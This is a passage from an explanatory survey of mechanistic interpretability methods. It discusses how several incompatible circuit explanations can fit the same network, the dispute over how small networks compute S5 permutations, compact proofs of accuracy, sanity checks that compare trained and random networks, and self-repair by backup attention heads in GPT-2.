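Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they explain the same behaviour in the same way but name different algorithms, or put the same algorithm in different places. By this definition, most of the explanations they counted are incompatible. But the definition covers several kinds of disagreement, and further experiments could resolve only some of them. For another XOR network, their appendix lists enough explanations in full to work through examples by hand. In these examples, N1, N2 and N3 are the neurons in the network's first hidden layer.

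Some pairs of explanations differ only in their labels. Consider the formulas "at least one input is 1, and not both are" and "it is not the case that both are 1 or neither is". Both map perfectly onto N1 and N2. In the first formula, N1 stands for "at least one" and N2 for "not both", while in the second they stand for "neither" and "both". The second explanation just swaps the 0s and 1s that the first assigns to N1 and N2. The two predict the same output after any intervention, so no experiment could tell them apart.

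Other pairs disagree about what a neuron responds to. One circuit in this network has 24 interpretations. Its neuron N1 is most active when both inputs are 0, less active when one input is 1, and least active when both are 1. N1 therefore computes "not both" with a low threshold and "neither" with a higher one. The same is true of N2. Half of the interpretations assign "not both" to N1 and "neither" to N2, and the other half do the reverse.

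An interchange intervention could tell these apart by running the network on 0, 1, where the output is 1, and copying in N1's activation from a run on 0, 0. If N1 computes "not both", the output should stay at 1, because "not both" is true of 0, 1 and of 0, 0. If N1 computes "neither", the output should change to 0. The search that starts from circuits never runs this test, because it checks each gate only on ordinary runs. The search that starts from algorithms does use interchange interventions, and all its perfect mappings for this network assign "both" or "not both" to N2. That favours the interpretations in which N1 computes "neither".

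A third kind of disagreement is about whether the output depends on a neuron at all, as with the idle variable in M*. Two of the 24 interpretations match on the first layer but differ on a second-layer neuron, N5. In one, nothing depends on N5, and in the other, the output can be 1 only if N5 is 1. Running the network on 0, 1 and copying in N5's activation from a run on 1, 1 would distinguish the two. The output should stay at 1 if N5 is idle and drop to 0 if it isn't.

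Some differences between interpretations would show only in states that no input produces. In one interpretation, N5 computes "N1 or N2". In another, it copies N1. If N1 means "not both" and N2 means "neither", the two always agree, since "neither" implies "not both". A researcher could force N1 to 0 and N2 to 1 and check N5's value. But the network's output would still be the same, because it doesn't depend on N5 in either interpretation.

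Explanations that disagree about location can each pass their own test. "At least one" has a perfect mapping to N1 and another to N3. Both mappings correctly predict the results of their own swaps, so they are compatible if that is all they imply. But if each also implies that the neuron it leaves out doesn't matter, both are wrong, because swapping the activation of either neuron can change the output. IIA can't detect this error because measuring it never involves intervening on neurons outside the mapping. Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter standard that would require a causal justification for leaving out any component.

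So the totals count explanations that passed one kind of test, and fewer would pass every kind. The totals are still a serious problem for common practice, because many published circuits have passed only one or two kinds of test. Méloux and colleagues list papers that refer to "the circuit" for a behaviour, which implies that there can be only one.

### How small networks combine permutations

In practice, researchers find one explanation, test it and publish it, without listing the alternatives. Two teams did this for small networks trained on the same group theory task, and they disagreed about the explanation.

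A group is a set with a rule for combining any two members into a third, subject to a few conditions. For example, the 120 ways to rearrange five items form a group called S5, where combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained networks with one hidden layer to take two members of a group, a and b, and output the combination ab.

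They concluded that the networks multiply matrices. A representation of a group assigns a matrix ρ(a) to each member a, so that ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). On their account, the network looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them in its hidden layer, and scores each possible answer c by the trace of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹). The trace is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal, and c⁻¹ is the member that undoes c. The right answer scores highest because it makes the product the identity matrix, which leaves everything where it is. For example, the matrix for a rotation by an angle θ in the plane has trace 2 cos θ, which is largest when θ is zero.

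The evidence for S5 looks strong. The weights that read in the two rearrangements consisted almost entirely of entries from two of the group's representations. The scores predicted from those two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the network's actual scores. Erasing the larger representation's ρ(ab) from the hidden layer raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, well above the 4.8 or so that random guessing would give. Erasing ρ(a) and ρ(b) made no difference, as expected if the answer depends only on the product.

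Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained the same kind of network on the same task and came to a different conclusion. They argued that the neurons sort rearrangements into sets called cosets, such as the set of all rearrangements that move the item in place 5 to place 1. They found no sign of matrix multiplication, except for a simple representation that records only whether a rearrangement is odd or even.

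Suppose a neuron tests whether two rearrangements, applied in turn, move the item in place 5 to place 1. The first moves that item to some place j, and the second moves whatever is in some place k to place 1, so the item ends up in place 1 exactly when j = k. If the five places have the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, and the neuron adds the value for k and subtracts the value for j, the result is zero exactly when j = k. Any other result is evidence that the item ends up elsewhere. A hidden neuron in these networks outputs zero when its input is negative, so it misses some mismatches, but a neuron with the signs reversed can detect those. With neurons for all 25 pairs of starting and finishing places, the network can work out the whole combined rearrangement.

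Stander and colleagues had evidence of similar strength. In 126 of 128 networks trained on S5, removing every neuron that showed no sign of sorting by coset left the accuracy unchanged. They also tested the mechanism with several interventions. Flipping the sign of one input's contribution reduced accuracy to zero, but flipping both signs did no harm, as expected if the two contributions have to cancel. They argued that most of the evidence for matrix multiplication also fits the coset explanation, because weights that depend only on the coset also tend to concentrate on a few representations.

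### Why the interventions didn't settle it

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, repeated those interventions as a reductio-style test. They used networks trained on addition modulo 53, where numbers wrap round to 0 after 52. Cosets come from smaller groups inside the main one. This group has none that would help, because 53 is prime, so the coset account must be false of these networks. The interventions had much the same effects anyway:

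| Change to the network | Accuracy on rearranging five items | Accuracy on addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Exchange the weights that read the two inputs | 1% | 3.85% |
| Flip the sign of one input's contribution | 0% | 0% |
| Flip both signs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Let neurons output the absolute value of their input | 100% | 99.88% |

The last change, replacing each hidden neuron's output with the absolute value of its input, reduced the loss. Stander and colleagues thought that only the coset account predicted this. The same change also reduced the loss for addition modulo 53, from 0.0711 to 0.0045. Wu and colleagues have a more general explanation. A hidden neuron with input x normally outputs x if x is positive and 0 otherwise, which equals (x + |x|)/2. If the x/2 parts cancel across neurons, only |x|/2 affects the answer. Replacing the output with |x| then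 doubles the network's scores, which lowers the loss by making a network that is already right more confident.

These interventions could have refuted the coset account if they had come out differently, but passing them was only weak evidence for it.

Wu and colleagues then examined the weights more closely and found a structure that accounts for both sets of observations. The matrices of the main S5 representation act on a four-dimensional space containing five evenly spaced vectors, and each matrix permutes these vectors. Each neuron's input weights depend on where the matrix sends one of these vectors. The weights are therefore built from entries of the representation, as Chughtai and colleagues observed, and have the same value for all rearrangements that send the vector to the same place, as Stander and colleagues observed. Wu and colleagues prove that a neuron's weights have this form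 exactly when both observations hold.

So both teams were right about individual neurons, but they disagreed about how the neurons work together. Wu and colleagues argue that neither team fully explained this. Chughtai and colleagues left the multiplication step as a black box. Stander and colleagues specified when a neuron's input is zero but not what it should be otherwise, and some networks that fit their description would give wrong answers.

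The new account also explains why networks learn one of S5's two four-dimensional representations much more often than the other, which had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. According to Wu and colleagues, a network needs a neuron for every ordered pair of vectors. The common representation has a set of five vectors, so it needs 25 neurons. The smallest set for the rarer one has ten vectors, so it needs 100 neurons.

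Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, use this dispute to argue for a system for auditing interpretability studies. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) continues the theoretical work on the task by analysing two-layer networks trained on every possible pair of inputs.

### Checking an explanation with a proof

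Wu and colleagues wanted a test that was harder to pass by accident. They used a method from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). The idea is that someone who understands how a network works should be able to prove that it is accurate without trying every input.

The proof comes from a program that receives the network's weights and a proposed explanation. It works in four steps:

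1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Find the margin M by which the idealised network scores the right answer above every wrong one.
3. For each pair of inputs x and y, calculate a limit L(x, y) on how much the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones in a way that matters.
4. Count the pairs for which M > L(x, y).

On those pairs, the differences are too small to change the answer, so the real network must be right. The share of such pairs is a guaranteed minimum for its accuracy. The program checks everything against the real weights, so a false explanation can only give a low minimum, never one above the network's true accuracy.

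Running the network on all 14,400 pairs would give its exact accuracy without requiring any understanding of how it works. An explanation therefore has to lead to a proof that is faster than this and still guarantees high accuracy. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which compares ways of judging interpretability claims, describes the method as a test of both accuracy and simplicity.

Wu and colleagues' account uses symmetry to save time. In their idealised network, the score for an answer z depends only on x⁻¹zy⁻¹, which is the identity exactly when z = xy. If the network answers one pair (x, y) correctly, it answers every pair correctly by the same margin, so step 2 takes a single run.

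They tried this on 100 networks trained on S5. Their explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of them, and the program took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every pair. But for about half of the networks, the guarantee was 0%. They inspected those networks and found that many did differ from the explanation. Some, for example, lacked neurons for certain pairs of vectors. All the networks had passed the earlier checks on individual neurons, so only the failed proofs revealed these differences.

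A program based on the coset account guaranteed 0% for every network. This is weaker evidence against the account than it sounds, because Wu and colleagues had to write the program themselves and fill in details that Stander and colleagues had left open. They acknowledge that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been too harsh. A low guarantee can mean that the explanation is wrong or incomplete, or that the proof is clumsy.

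A high guarantee is much more informative because it covers every input and, in this case, requires the real weights to be close to the predicted ones. Matching outputs alone would not require that. But a high guarantee does not show that the explanation is the only one, since a different description of the same weights could support an equally good proof.

### Does an explanation have to be unique?

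Méloux and colleagues consider the view that an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict and control a network, even if another explanation works equally well. Physicists accept something similar in classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions use different terms but make the same predictions.

This reply seems right for explanations that agree about every intervention, such as the pair that differed only in their labels. It is less convincing when explanations disagree about the effects of changing the network. Each of the 85 XOR circuits can do the task alone, so finding one is enough to reproduce the behaviour, but removing the behaviour requires knowing whether anything would still produce it after that circuit is gone. The reply therefore works only if we have said what the explanation is for and checked that the remaining candidates agree on what matters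 for that purpose.

Another option is to choose the simplest explanation, though Méloux and colleagues doubt that this is enough. In their experiments, simplicity did not single out one explanation, and they question whether a researcher should dismiss a quite different explanation just because it involves one more neuron.

### From toy networks to large models

These networks are tiny, and large language models might be different. Méloux and colleagues accept this but think that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales should show why. In their experiments, the number of explanations rose with the size of the network and fell with the number of tasks. A language model has far more neurons and also performs far more tasks, and we can't tell from these experiments which effect would be stronger.

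The methods don't scale well. Nobody can list every circuit in a language model. The original work on compact proofs used one-layer transformers that find the largest number in a list, and it identified a major obstacle to going further: small errors with no apparent structure add up and spoil the proof's guarantee.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, accept that a model may have many valid explanations. They ask whether two models work in the same way, without specifying how either works, which is an easier question that they can study in larger models. They create variants of each model by altering parts that seem irrelevant to the task, then check whether a model's activations resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other model. The score is near 1 when the activations don't distinguish the two models and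 near 0 when they do.

They first tried this on 600 small transformers that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They knew how each one worked because they had built them from six hand-written programs, four that sort the list and two that count duplicates. Pairs of models from different sorting programs scored 0.43 on average, while pairs of one sorting and one counting model scored 0.01.

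Sun and Toneva then compared language models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families, with up to 2.9 billion parameters, on a task like the one about Juana, Kristi and the mango. Earlier studies had found that the two families use different circuits for it. The average score was 0.13 between the families, and 0.73 and 0.92 within them. This is some evidence that different ways of doing a task can be distinguished in larger models. However, Sun and Toneva relied on the circuits from those earlier studies to decide which parts of a language model were irrelevant. If a model has several valid circuits, a part that is irrelevant to one may belong to another.

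## The same analysis run on networks that have learned nothing

When researchers find something inside a language model, they usually present it as something the model learned. If so, the finding depends on the trained weights, and it should disappear, or at least become much weaker, when researchers replace those weights with random numbers and repeat the analysis. The random network has the same layers and receives the same text, but it has no skills or knowledge. If the analysis gives equally good results on both networks, those results are not evidence of learning.

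The non-linear alignment maps described earlier failed this check because they also fitted an algorithm to untrained language models. Some tools in wider use also do poorly on it.

### From a dead salmon to saliency maps

A famous earlier example of this check comes from neuroscience, in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*. Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in social situations and asking it to identify each person's emotion. For each of 8,064 small blocks of the scan, they compared the signal during the photographs with the signal during rest. The difference passed a common threshold for statistical significance in 16 blocks, several of which formed a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity.

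That threshold lets through about one block in 1,000 by chance, so a search through 8,064 blocks should produce around eight false positives even when there is nothing to find. When Bennett and colleagues corrected for the number of tests, no significant blocks remained. The standard software could make this correction, but many researchers skipped it. In the journal version of the study, Bennett and colleagues found that 67 of 260 brain-imaging studies from the 2008 issues of *NeuroImage* had not used a correction.

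In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) ran a similar check on image classifiers. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a network's answer. They made maps with a trained network, randomised its weights layer by layer from the output back, and made the maps again. The simplest method, which shows how strongly each pixel affects the output, gave very different maps. But the maps from guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values as it works back through the network, hardly changed even when every weight was random. A map that doesn't depend on the weights can't help an engineer find a fault in what the network has learned.

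People can easily miss this by eye. The output of an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines objects without using a neural network, looked much like some of the saliency maps. Maps from two other methods still showed the shape of a bird after Adebayo and colleagues randomised several blocks of layers, although they no longer matched the originals in which pixels counted for the answer and which counted against it.

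They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. Such a network can memorise the labels, but it learns nothing about how images relate to their correct labels. Comparing against it tests a narrower claim than comparing against a network with random weights. If an explanation of how a network reads CT scans stayed the same after the network was trained on shuffled diagnoses, it could not explain what connects a scan to the right diagnosis.

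Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that a trained and a random network can produce similar maps because the task is easy. When the image is a handwritten digit on a blank background, the digit is the only thing to highlight. A random network's map may highlight it just as a trained network's should, even if the method is sensitive to the weights. So they designed tasks where the right map would look different from a random network's. In one, each image paired an object from one group, such as an espresso, with an object from another, such as a baboon, and the correct label always came from the first group. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the first group's object with the trained network, but both objects with the random one. The earlier failure may therefore have had more to do with the images than with the method.

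### Autoencoders trained on random transformers

An SAE can have tens of thousands of features, too many for people to label by hand, so researchers have a language model describe each feature based on the passages that activate it most. They then give a language model passages with some words marked, and it uses the description to judge whether the marked words are the ones that activate the feature. The more accurate these judgements, the higher the feature's automated interpretability score.

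Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether this score depends on training. They trained SAEs on models from the Pythia family with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on three random versions of each model:

- the model as it was before any training;
- a version with random numbers in place of all the weights, with the same average and spread as the trained ones;
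- a similar version that kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token as it enters the network.

They also made a control that kept the trained weights but received random noise in place of each token's embedding. The noise was different every time a word appeared, so the control's activations carried no information about which words were in the text.

Heap and colleagues scored 100 features from each SAE. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. On measures of how well the SAE reconstructs activations, the trained version was also broadly closer to the random versions than to the control. In the smallest model, the random versions scored lower than the trained one, but this gap narrowed in larger models. Training some of the SAEs on ten times as much text made little difference.

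One possible reason is that a random network still responds consistently to the same token, so an SAE can find a feature for that token, and such a feature is easy to describe. For example, one feature from an untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model was active on the word "papers", whether the passage was about sanding, student essays or the documents a driver should carry, and its description correctly identified the word.

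Heap and colleagues therefore measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. Their measure, entropy, is 0 when all the activity is on a single token and rises as more tokens contribute. In the trained models, entropy increased from the early layers to the later ones. In the random versions, it tended to be lower and did not rise in the same way. The trained model also had some features that were active on many different tokens and still had accurate descriptions. The average interpretability score does not reflect this difference, because a feature for one word counts as much as a feature for an abstract idea.

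Some simple algebra shows how a random layer can preserve the structure that SAEs look for. Suppose a list of activations x equals Dz, with most entries of z zero. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

Wx = W(Dz) = (WD)z

The dictionary is now WD, but z is the same as before. If an SAE could find z in the input, it may be able to find z in the output too.

Real layers also include non-linear steps. When Heap and colleagues passed word vectors through a small random network with such a step, SAEs could describe the outputs more sparsely than the inputs. The same happened when the inputs were pure noise, so random networks may add apparent structure as well as preserve it. Heap and colleagues left open which effect matters more in transformers.

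### Autoencoders with random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the SAE instead. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that the two designs challenge different sources of apparent interpretability. With a random language model, there is nothing learned for an SAE to find, whereas randomising parts of the SAE tests whether a high score shows that an SAE has found what a trained model learned.

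An SAE has an encoder, which computes how active each feature is, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activations from a dictionary of one direction per feature. Korznikov and colleagues trained some SAEs with a frozen random encoder and others with frozen random decoder directions. In a "soft-frozen" version, the decoder directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points (1 would mean no movement).

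They compared these with fully trained SAEs on reconstruction, automated interpretability and two further measures. One was how accurately the single most relevant feature predicts a concept such as sentiment, where guessing would score 0.5. The other was editing. For example, they copied feature values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and checked whether the model then placed Paris in Japan while still giving French as its language. These are the results for one SAE design at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, averaged over three runs:

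| Version of the SAE | Variance explained | Predicting concepts | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Random decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Random encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The soft-frozen version also had an interpretability score of 0.88, against 0.90 for the fully trained one.

Korznikov and colleagues describe their baselines as matching trained SAEs, but this relies on picking the best baseline for each measure, and no single baseline came close on all of them. They also ran the comparison at a later layer of Gemma and in Llama-3-8B, a larger model from Meta, which gave 30 comparisons per measure. The fully trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 on reconstruction, 21 on predicting concepts and 20 on editing. The other comparisons are weak evidence that the trained SAE and the baseline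 are equal, because each version was run only three times. A more accurate summary is that trained SAEs usually score higher, but often not by much.

The editing scores average success at changing the target fact and success at leaving other facts alone, so an edit that does nothing should score about 0.5. In Llama and the later Gemma layer, even fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53, so a baseline that did nothing would score almost as well.

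At layer 12, where there was more room for a difference, the soft-frozen SAE did as well as the trained one. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that its directions have practically no chance of coming within a similarity of 0.8 of any particular true feature. But a direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still turn by about 37 degrees, enough to raise its similarity to a chosen feature from around 0 to 0.6. The soft-frozen SAE could therefore have learned a good deal. The editing score was about 0.56 when the directions could not move at all, and 0.68 when they had to keep a similarity of at least 0.95 with their starting points. Good editing seems to require only a little learning in the decoder.

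In a separate experiment, Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, so they could check directly whether SAEs found them. They gave each SAE the correct number of features and the correct sparsity. When all the features were equally common, three of the four SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance, yet one of these three found only 3 of the 3,200 features. The fourth design, TopK, found 99.9% of them. When some features were much rarer than others, which is more realistic, TopK found 43% and the other designs 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations well while finding almost none of the right features. It is less clear how often this happens in language models, whose features, unlike these, are not independent of one another.

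### Explanations as statistical estimates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) collects cases of this kind. It reports that saliency maps, probes, SAEs, circuits and causal abstraction have all produced plausible explanations of random networks. In the paper's own example, a probe on a randomised version of BERT, an older language model, predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than chance.

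Their first remedy is to compare a finding with random networks instead of random guessing. A researcher applies the method to the trained network and records a score, such as a probe's accuracy, then does the same with B copies of the network that have different random weights. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

Méloux and colleagues used 20 random copies, so the lowest possible p-value was 1/21, or about 0.048. A finding therefore had to beat every copy to pass the usual threshold of 0.05.

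They tried this on probes for three properties. Probes for sentiment did much better than guessing at every layer of the trained BERT, but the test couldn't distinguish them from probes on the random copies at any layer. Probes for parts of speech passed the test only in the middle layers. The sentiment result doesn't rule out that BERT has learned something about sentiment, because one random copy that scores well by chance is enough to make a layer fail, and the trained model's advantage grew in the later layers.

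The third property was the location of places, in a Pythia model with 160 million parameters. The researchers kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the layers above them. The embeddings alone contained some information about latitude and longitude, but probes on the trained model's final layers did better than probes on random layers. This supports the narrower claim that the layers learned to represent location beyond what the embeddings supply.

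Méloux and colleagues consider random weights a very low bar. They want researchers to treat every explanation as a statistical estimate, much like the estimated effect of a drug. The researcher would first specify which questions about the network the explanation should answer, what form it may take, and how to measure a wrong answer. The error of an explanation e is then

L(e) = the average, over the chosen questions q, of D(the network's true answer to q, e's answer to q)

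where D measures how far apart the two answers are. The best explanation is the one with the lowest error. The problem is identifiable if only one explanation achieves this, ignoring differences that the researcher has agreed don't matter. That depends on the questions. If they are only about inputs and outputs, for example, M and M* always have the same error.

Because data are limited, Méloux and colleagues also want researchers to report how uncertain an explanation is and to test it against specific alternatives. For example, Heap and colleagues found a feature in a trained Pythia model whose description was about economic concepts, growth and business. In its three top examples, the feature was active on the word "Development" in phrases like "Economic Development Authority". An obvious alternative is that it responds to that word or phrase rather than to economics in general. Testing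 it on passages about economic growth that never use the word would help decide between these explanations, but a comparison with random weights would not.

Under the proposal, researchers still choose which questions to ask and which forms of explanation to allow, and Méloux and colleagues accept that the right choice depends on the purpose. Once a researcher has stated these choices publicly, others can check whether the evidence can single out one explanation.

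### What a failed check means

Unlike the false positives in the salmon scan, which came from noise and disappeared after a standard correction, the structure in a random network is repeatable. The feature for "papers" would be active on the same word in new text, and more data would only make it clearer. Heap and colleagues suggest that an SAE may accurately describe the simple computation that a random network performs. Similarly, Adebayo and colleagues point to image networks whose architecture lets them remove noise from a picture after fitting to that picture alone. A layer can therefore carry information about a word whether the network is trained or random, and the check refutes only the inference that the network must have learned something because that information is present.

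The result also depends on the metric and the data. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work in which automated interpretability scores did distinguish trained single-layer networks from random ones. In another study, SAEs found much more meaningful structure in models trained on chess than in random ones. Heap and colleagues think language may be unusual because a rare concept often has its own rare word, which a random network can pass along intact. A useful idea in chess, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, has no such marker in the input.

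When trained and random networks get the same score, the score is no longer evidence that a feature was learned, but the feature may still be there. Heap and colleagues and Korznikov and colleagues present their results as criticisms of the metrics, not as proof that SAEs find nothing. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training the random baselines alongside any new SAE design and comparing the two on each measure separately, instead of giving the design a single pass or fail.

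A large gap between the trained and random models' scores would show that training affected the score, but not that a feature's description is correct. The comparison also can't show whether a model's output depends on the feature. A random language model predicts text so badly that it has no behaviour worth explaining, so Heap and colleagues treat the effect of SAE reconstructions on prediction as meaningful only for the trained model.

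## Removing one part when another can take over

When researchers ablate a component and the model's output doesn't change, the component may be irrelevant to that output. It may also contribute to that output in every ordinary run, with another part of the model able to take over when it is removed.

### Two kinds of redundancy

Suppose a network implements an OR gate, outputting 1 if component A or component B is active, and both are active on some input. Ablating either one leaves the output at 1 because the other is still active. The output changes to 0 only if both are ablated. This is overdetermination, as with the two lethal doses of poison.

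Now suppose that A normally does the job alone, and B switches on only when A is missing. Philosophers call this preemption. Ablating A, B or both gives the same three results as before, so these tests can't separate the two cases. A fourth test can. The researcher ablates A while holding B at the value it had in the normal run:

| Intervention | Output if A and B are both active | Output if B is only a backup |
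|---|---|---|
| Ablate A | 1 | 1 |
| Ablate B | 1 | 1 |
| Ablate both | 0 | 0 |
| Ablate A and hold B at its normal value | 1 | 0 |

The computer scientist Joseph Halpern included the same step in his definition of a cause. According to Dyrkolbotn, the definition lets one hold other variables at their actual values while changing the suspected cause. In the backup case, A therefore counts as a cause of the output, even though B would have taken over if A had been removed. If A and B are both active, changing either one alone leaves the output the same, but changing both alters it, so each counts as part of a joint cause.

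### Testing one component at a time

In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) argues that interpretability research has inherited the weakness of the "but for" test. Most methods intervene on one component at a time and keep the components with a large enough effect. This systematically misses redundant causes, and more prompts of the same kind won't reveal them.

The same problem can arise with real neurons, which are not simply on or off. Suppose two neurons can each push a third close to its maximum. The third neuron's activation is barely higher with both active than with one, so ablating either makes little difference. A researcher who keeps only components whose ablation has an effect above some threshold would discard both.

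Mueller argues that accepting a few omissions to keep the search manageable could bias the overall picture of how models work, because some kinds of behaviour may be more redundant than others.

Mueller expects backups to be easier to find than simultaneous causes, because a researcher can ablate the components already discovered and look for new ones. This assumes that ablation reveals the original component, which it does if the backup compensates only partly. In the table above, however, ablating A has no effect at all. Mueller also concedes that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several components contribute to the same answer, their effects often add up, in which case each has a measurable effect of its own.

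Because of compensation, the last step in a chain may also not depend on the first, even though each step depends on the one before it. In an example that Mueller takes from the philosopher Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but would also have survived without the boulder. Checking each link of a circuit separately therefore doesn't show that the output depends on the circuit's first component.

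### The circuit that copies a name

The best-known backups are in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 144 attention heads. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues studied how it does indirect object identification, which means completing sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They measured the logit difference, which is the model's score for the right name minus its score for the other name. It averaged 3.56, and the right name scored higher 99.3% of the time.

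Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 heads. Some detect that "John" appears twice, and others use this information to steer attention away from "John". Three "name mover" heads then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. The researchers found the name movers by measuring each head's direct effect, altering what the head sends to the output without letting the change affect other heads.

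When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers, which looked essential by that measure, the logit difference fell by only 5%. They repeated their search in the damaged model and found other heads doing the copying. They labelled the eight with the largest direct effects "backup name movers". In the undamaged model, four of these closely resembled name movers. The other four behaved differently, and two of those, for instance, copied both names equally.

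This discovery affected how they judged their own circuit. It was fairly faithful, meaning that it performed almost as well as the full model (87% of the logit difference) when they ablated everything else. But if a model runs two identical circuits in parallel and joins them with an OR gate, either one is faithful by itself. So they added a requirement called completeness:

|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small for every set K of components in the circuit

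Here F is the average logit difference, C is the circuit, M is the whole model, and ∖K means "with K ablated". If C is only one of two parallel circuits, ablating all of C leaves nothing in C, but the model still has the other circuit, so the gap is large.

The 26-head circuit did well when K was a random set or a whole class of heads, such as the name movers. But a search for the worst sets found one with a gap of 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The sets it found mixed heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues could not explain most of them.

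### Self-repair in other models

Wang and colleagues suspected that the backups came from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network so it learns to cope without them. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. They gave it 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport someone plays, and replaced one attention layer's output with its output on another prompt. A later attention layer often then contributed more to the answer. Some other layers that normally lower the leading answer's score also lowered it less. Around the middle of the network, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score.

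In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) moved from facts to ordinary training text, and from whole layers to single heads, in several families of models. They defined self-repair as the change in the correct token's score minus the change in the head's direct contribution to that score. If a head contributes 0.5 and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly between tokens, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

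Some of this repair comes from LayerNorm rather than from another part taking over. LayerNorm divides the activations by their overall size before the model computes its final scores. Ablating a head often reduces that size, so the division amplifies whatever remains. Rushing and Nanda estimate, very roughly, that this offsets 30% of a head's direct contribution.

Removing a component can also have a small effect because a later component was counteracting it. Suppose a head adds x to a token's score and a later neuron subtracts 0.7x in response. Ablating the head also stops the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3x, even though nothing has taken over the head's job. *Copy Suppression* (2023) reports both this effect and genuine replacement in the name task. When the name movers are ablated, backup heads attend more to the right name and copy it, while heads that normally suppress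 that name attend to it less.

### Newer measurements

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, developed a way to find backups without knowing in advance what they look like. It starts from a set S of components that researchers have already identified, such as the three name movers. For every other head u, it calculates

score(u) = (effect of ablating u when S is already ablated) − (effect of ablating u when S is intact)

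The effect is how much the model's output probabilities change. A backup should have a high score because its effect is much larger once S is removed.

Gong and colleagues prove that the comparison can be necessary. While S is intact, a completely dormant backup and an irrelevant head can have the same activation, gradient and lack of effect when ablated, in which case no score computed from those measurements can distinguish them. In GPT-2 small, the best such score ranked one of the eight documented backups above a randomly chosen other head 66.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 94.1% for the new score.

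They also tested whether the backups do the repairing. On their prompts, ablating the name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, while the combined direct contribution of the backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. They then ran the fourth test from the table. Holding the backups at their normal outputs while ablating the name movers lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57. Holding the eight heads with the highest scores lowered it by 0.90, compared with 0.27 for eight random heads, although the random figure varied widely.

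These heads seem to respond specifically to losing the name movers, rather than to any damage of this size. Gong and colleagues ablated 16 other sets of three heads, matched to the name movers in depth and in how much ablating them disturbed the output. With these sets ablated, the ranking was slightly worse than chance at identifying the documented backups.

The evidence from elsewhere is weaker. Gong and colleagues compared their scores with the results of holding individual heads fixed, in 12 cases covering four mechanisms. The scores and results agreed in direction in 11 cases, but the average agreement between their rankings was only 0.12. Gong and colleagues also used the method to complete circuits in eight other models. The chosen heads did better than random ones in all eight, but better than each model's next most likely candidates in only five.

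*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) measured the documented backup heads one by one and found that they don't all behave the same way. Three of the four heads that resemble name movers had about the same effect whether or not the name movers were present, so they seem to work alongside the name movers rather than replace them. Other heads did behave like backups. When the name movers were absent, one head's effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31, and another went from harming the task (−0.36) to helping it (0.24). This is compatible with the large increase that Gong and colleagues found, since a few heads could account for most of the group's response.

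### Necessity and sufficiency

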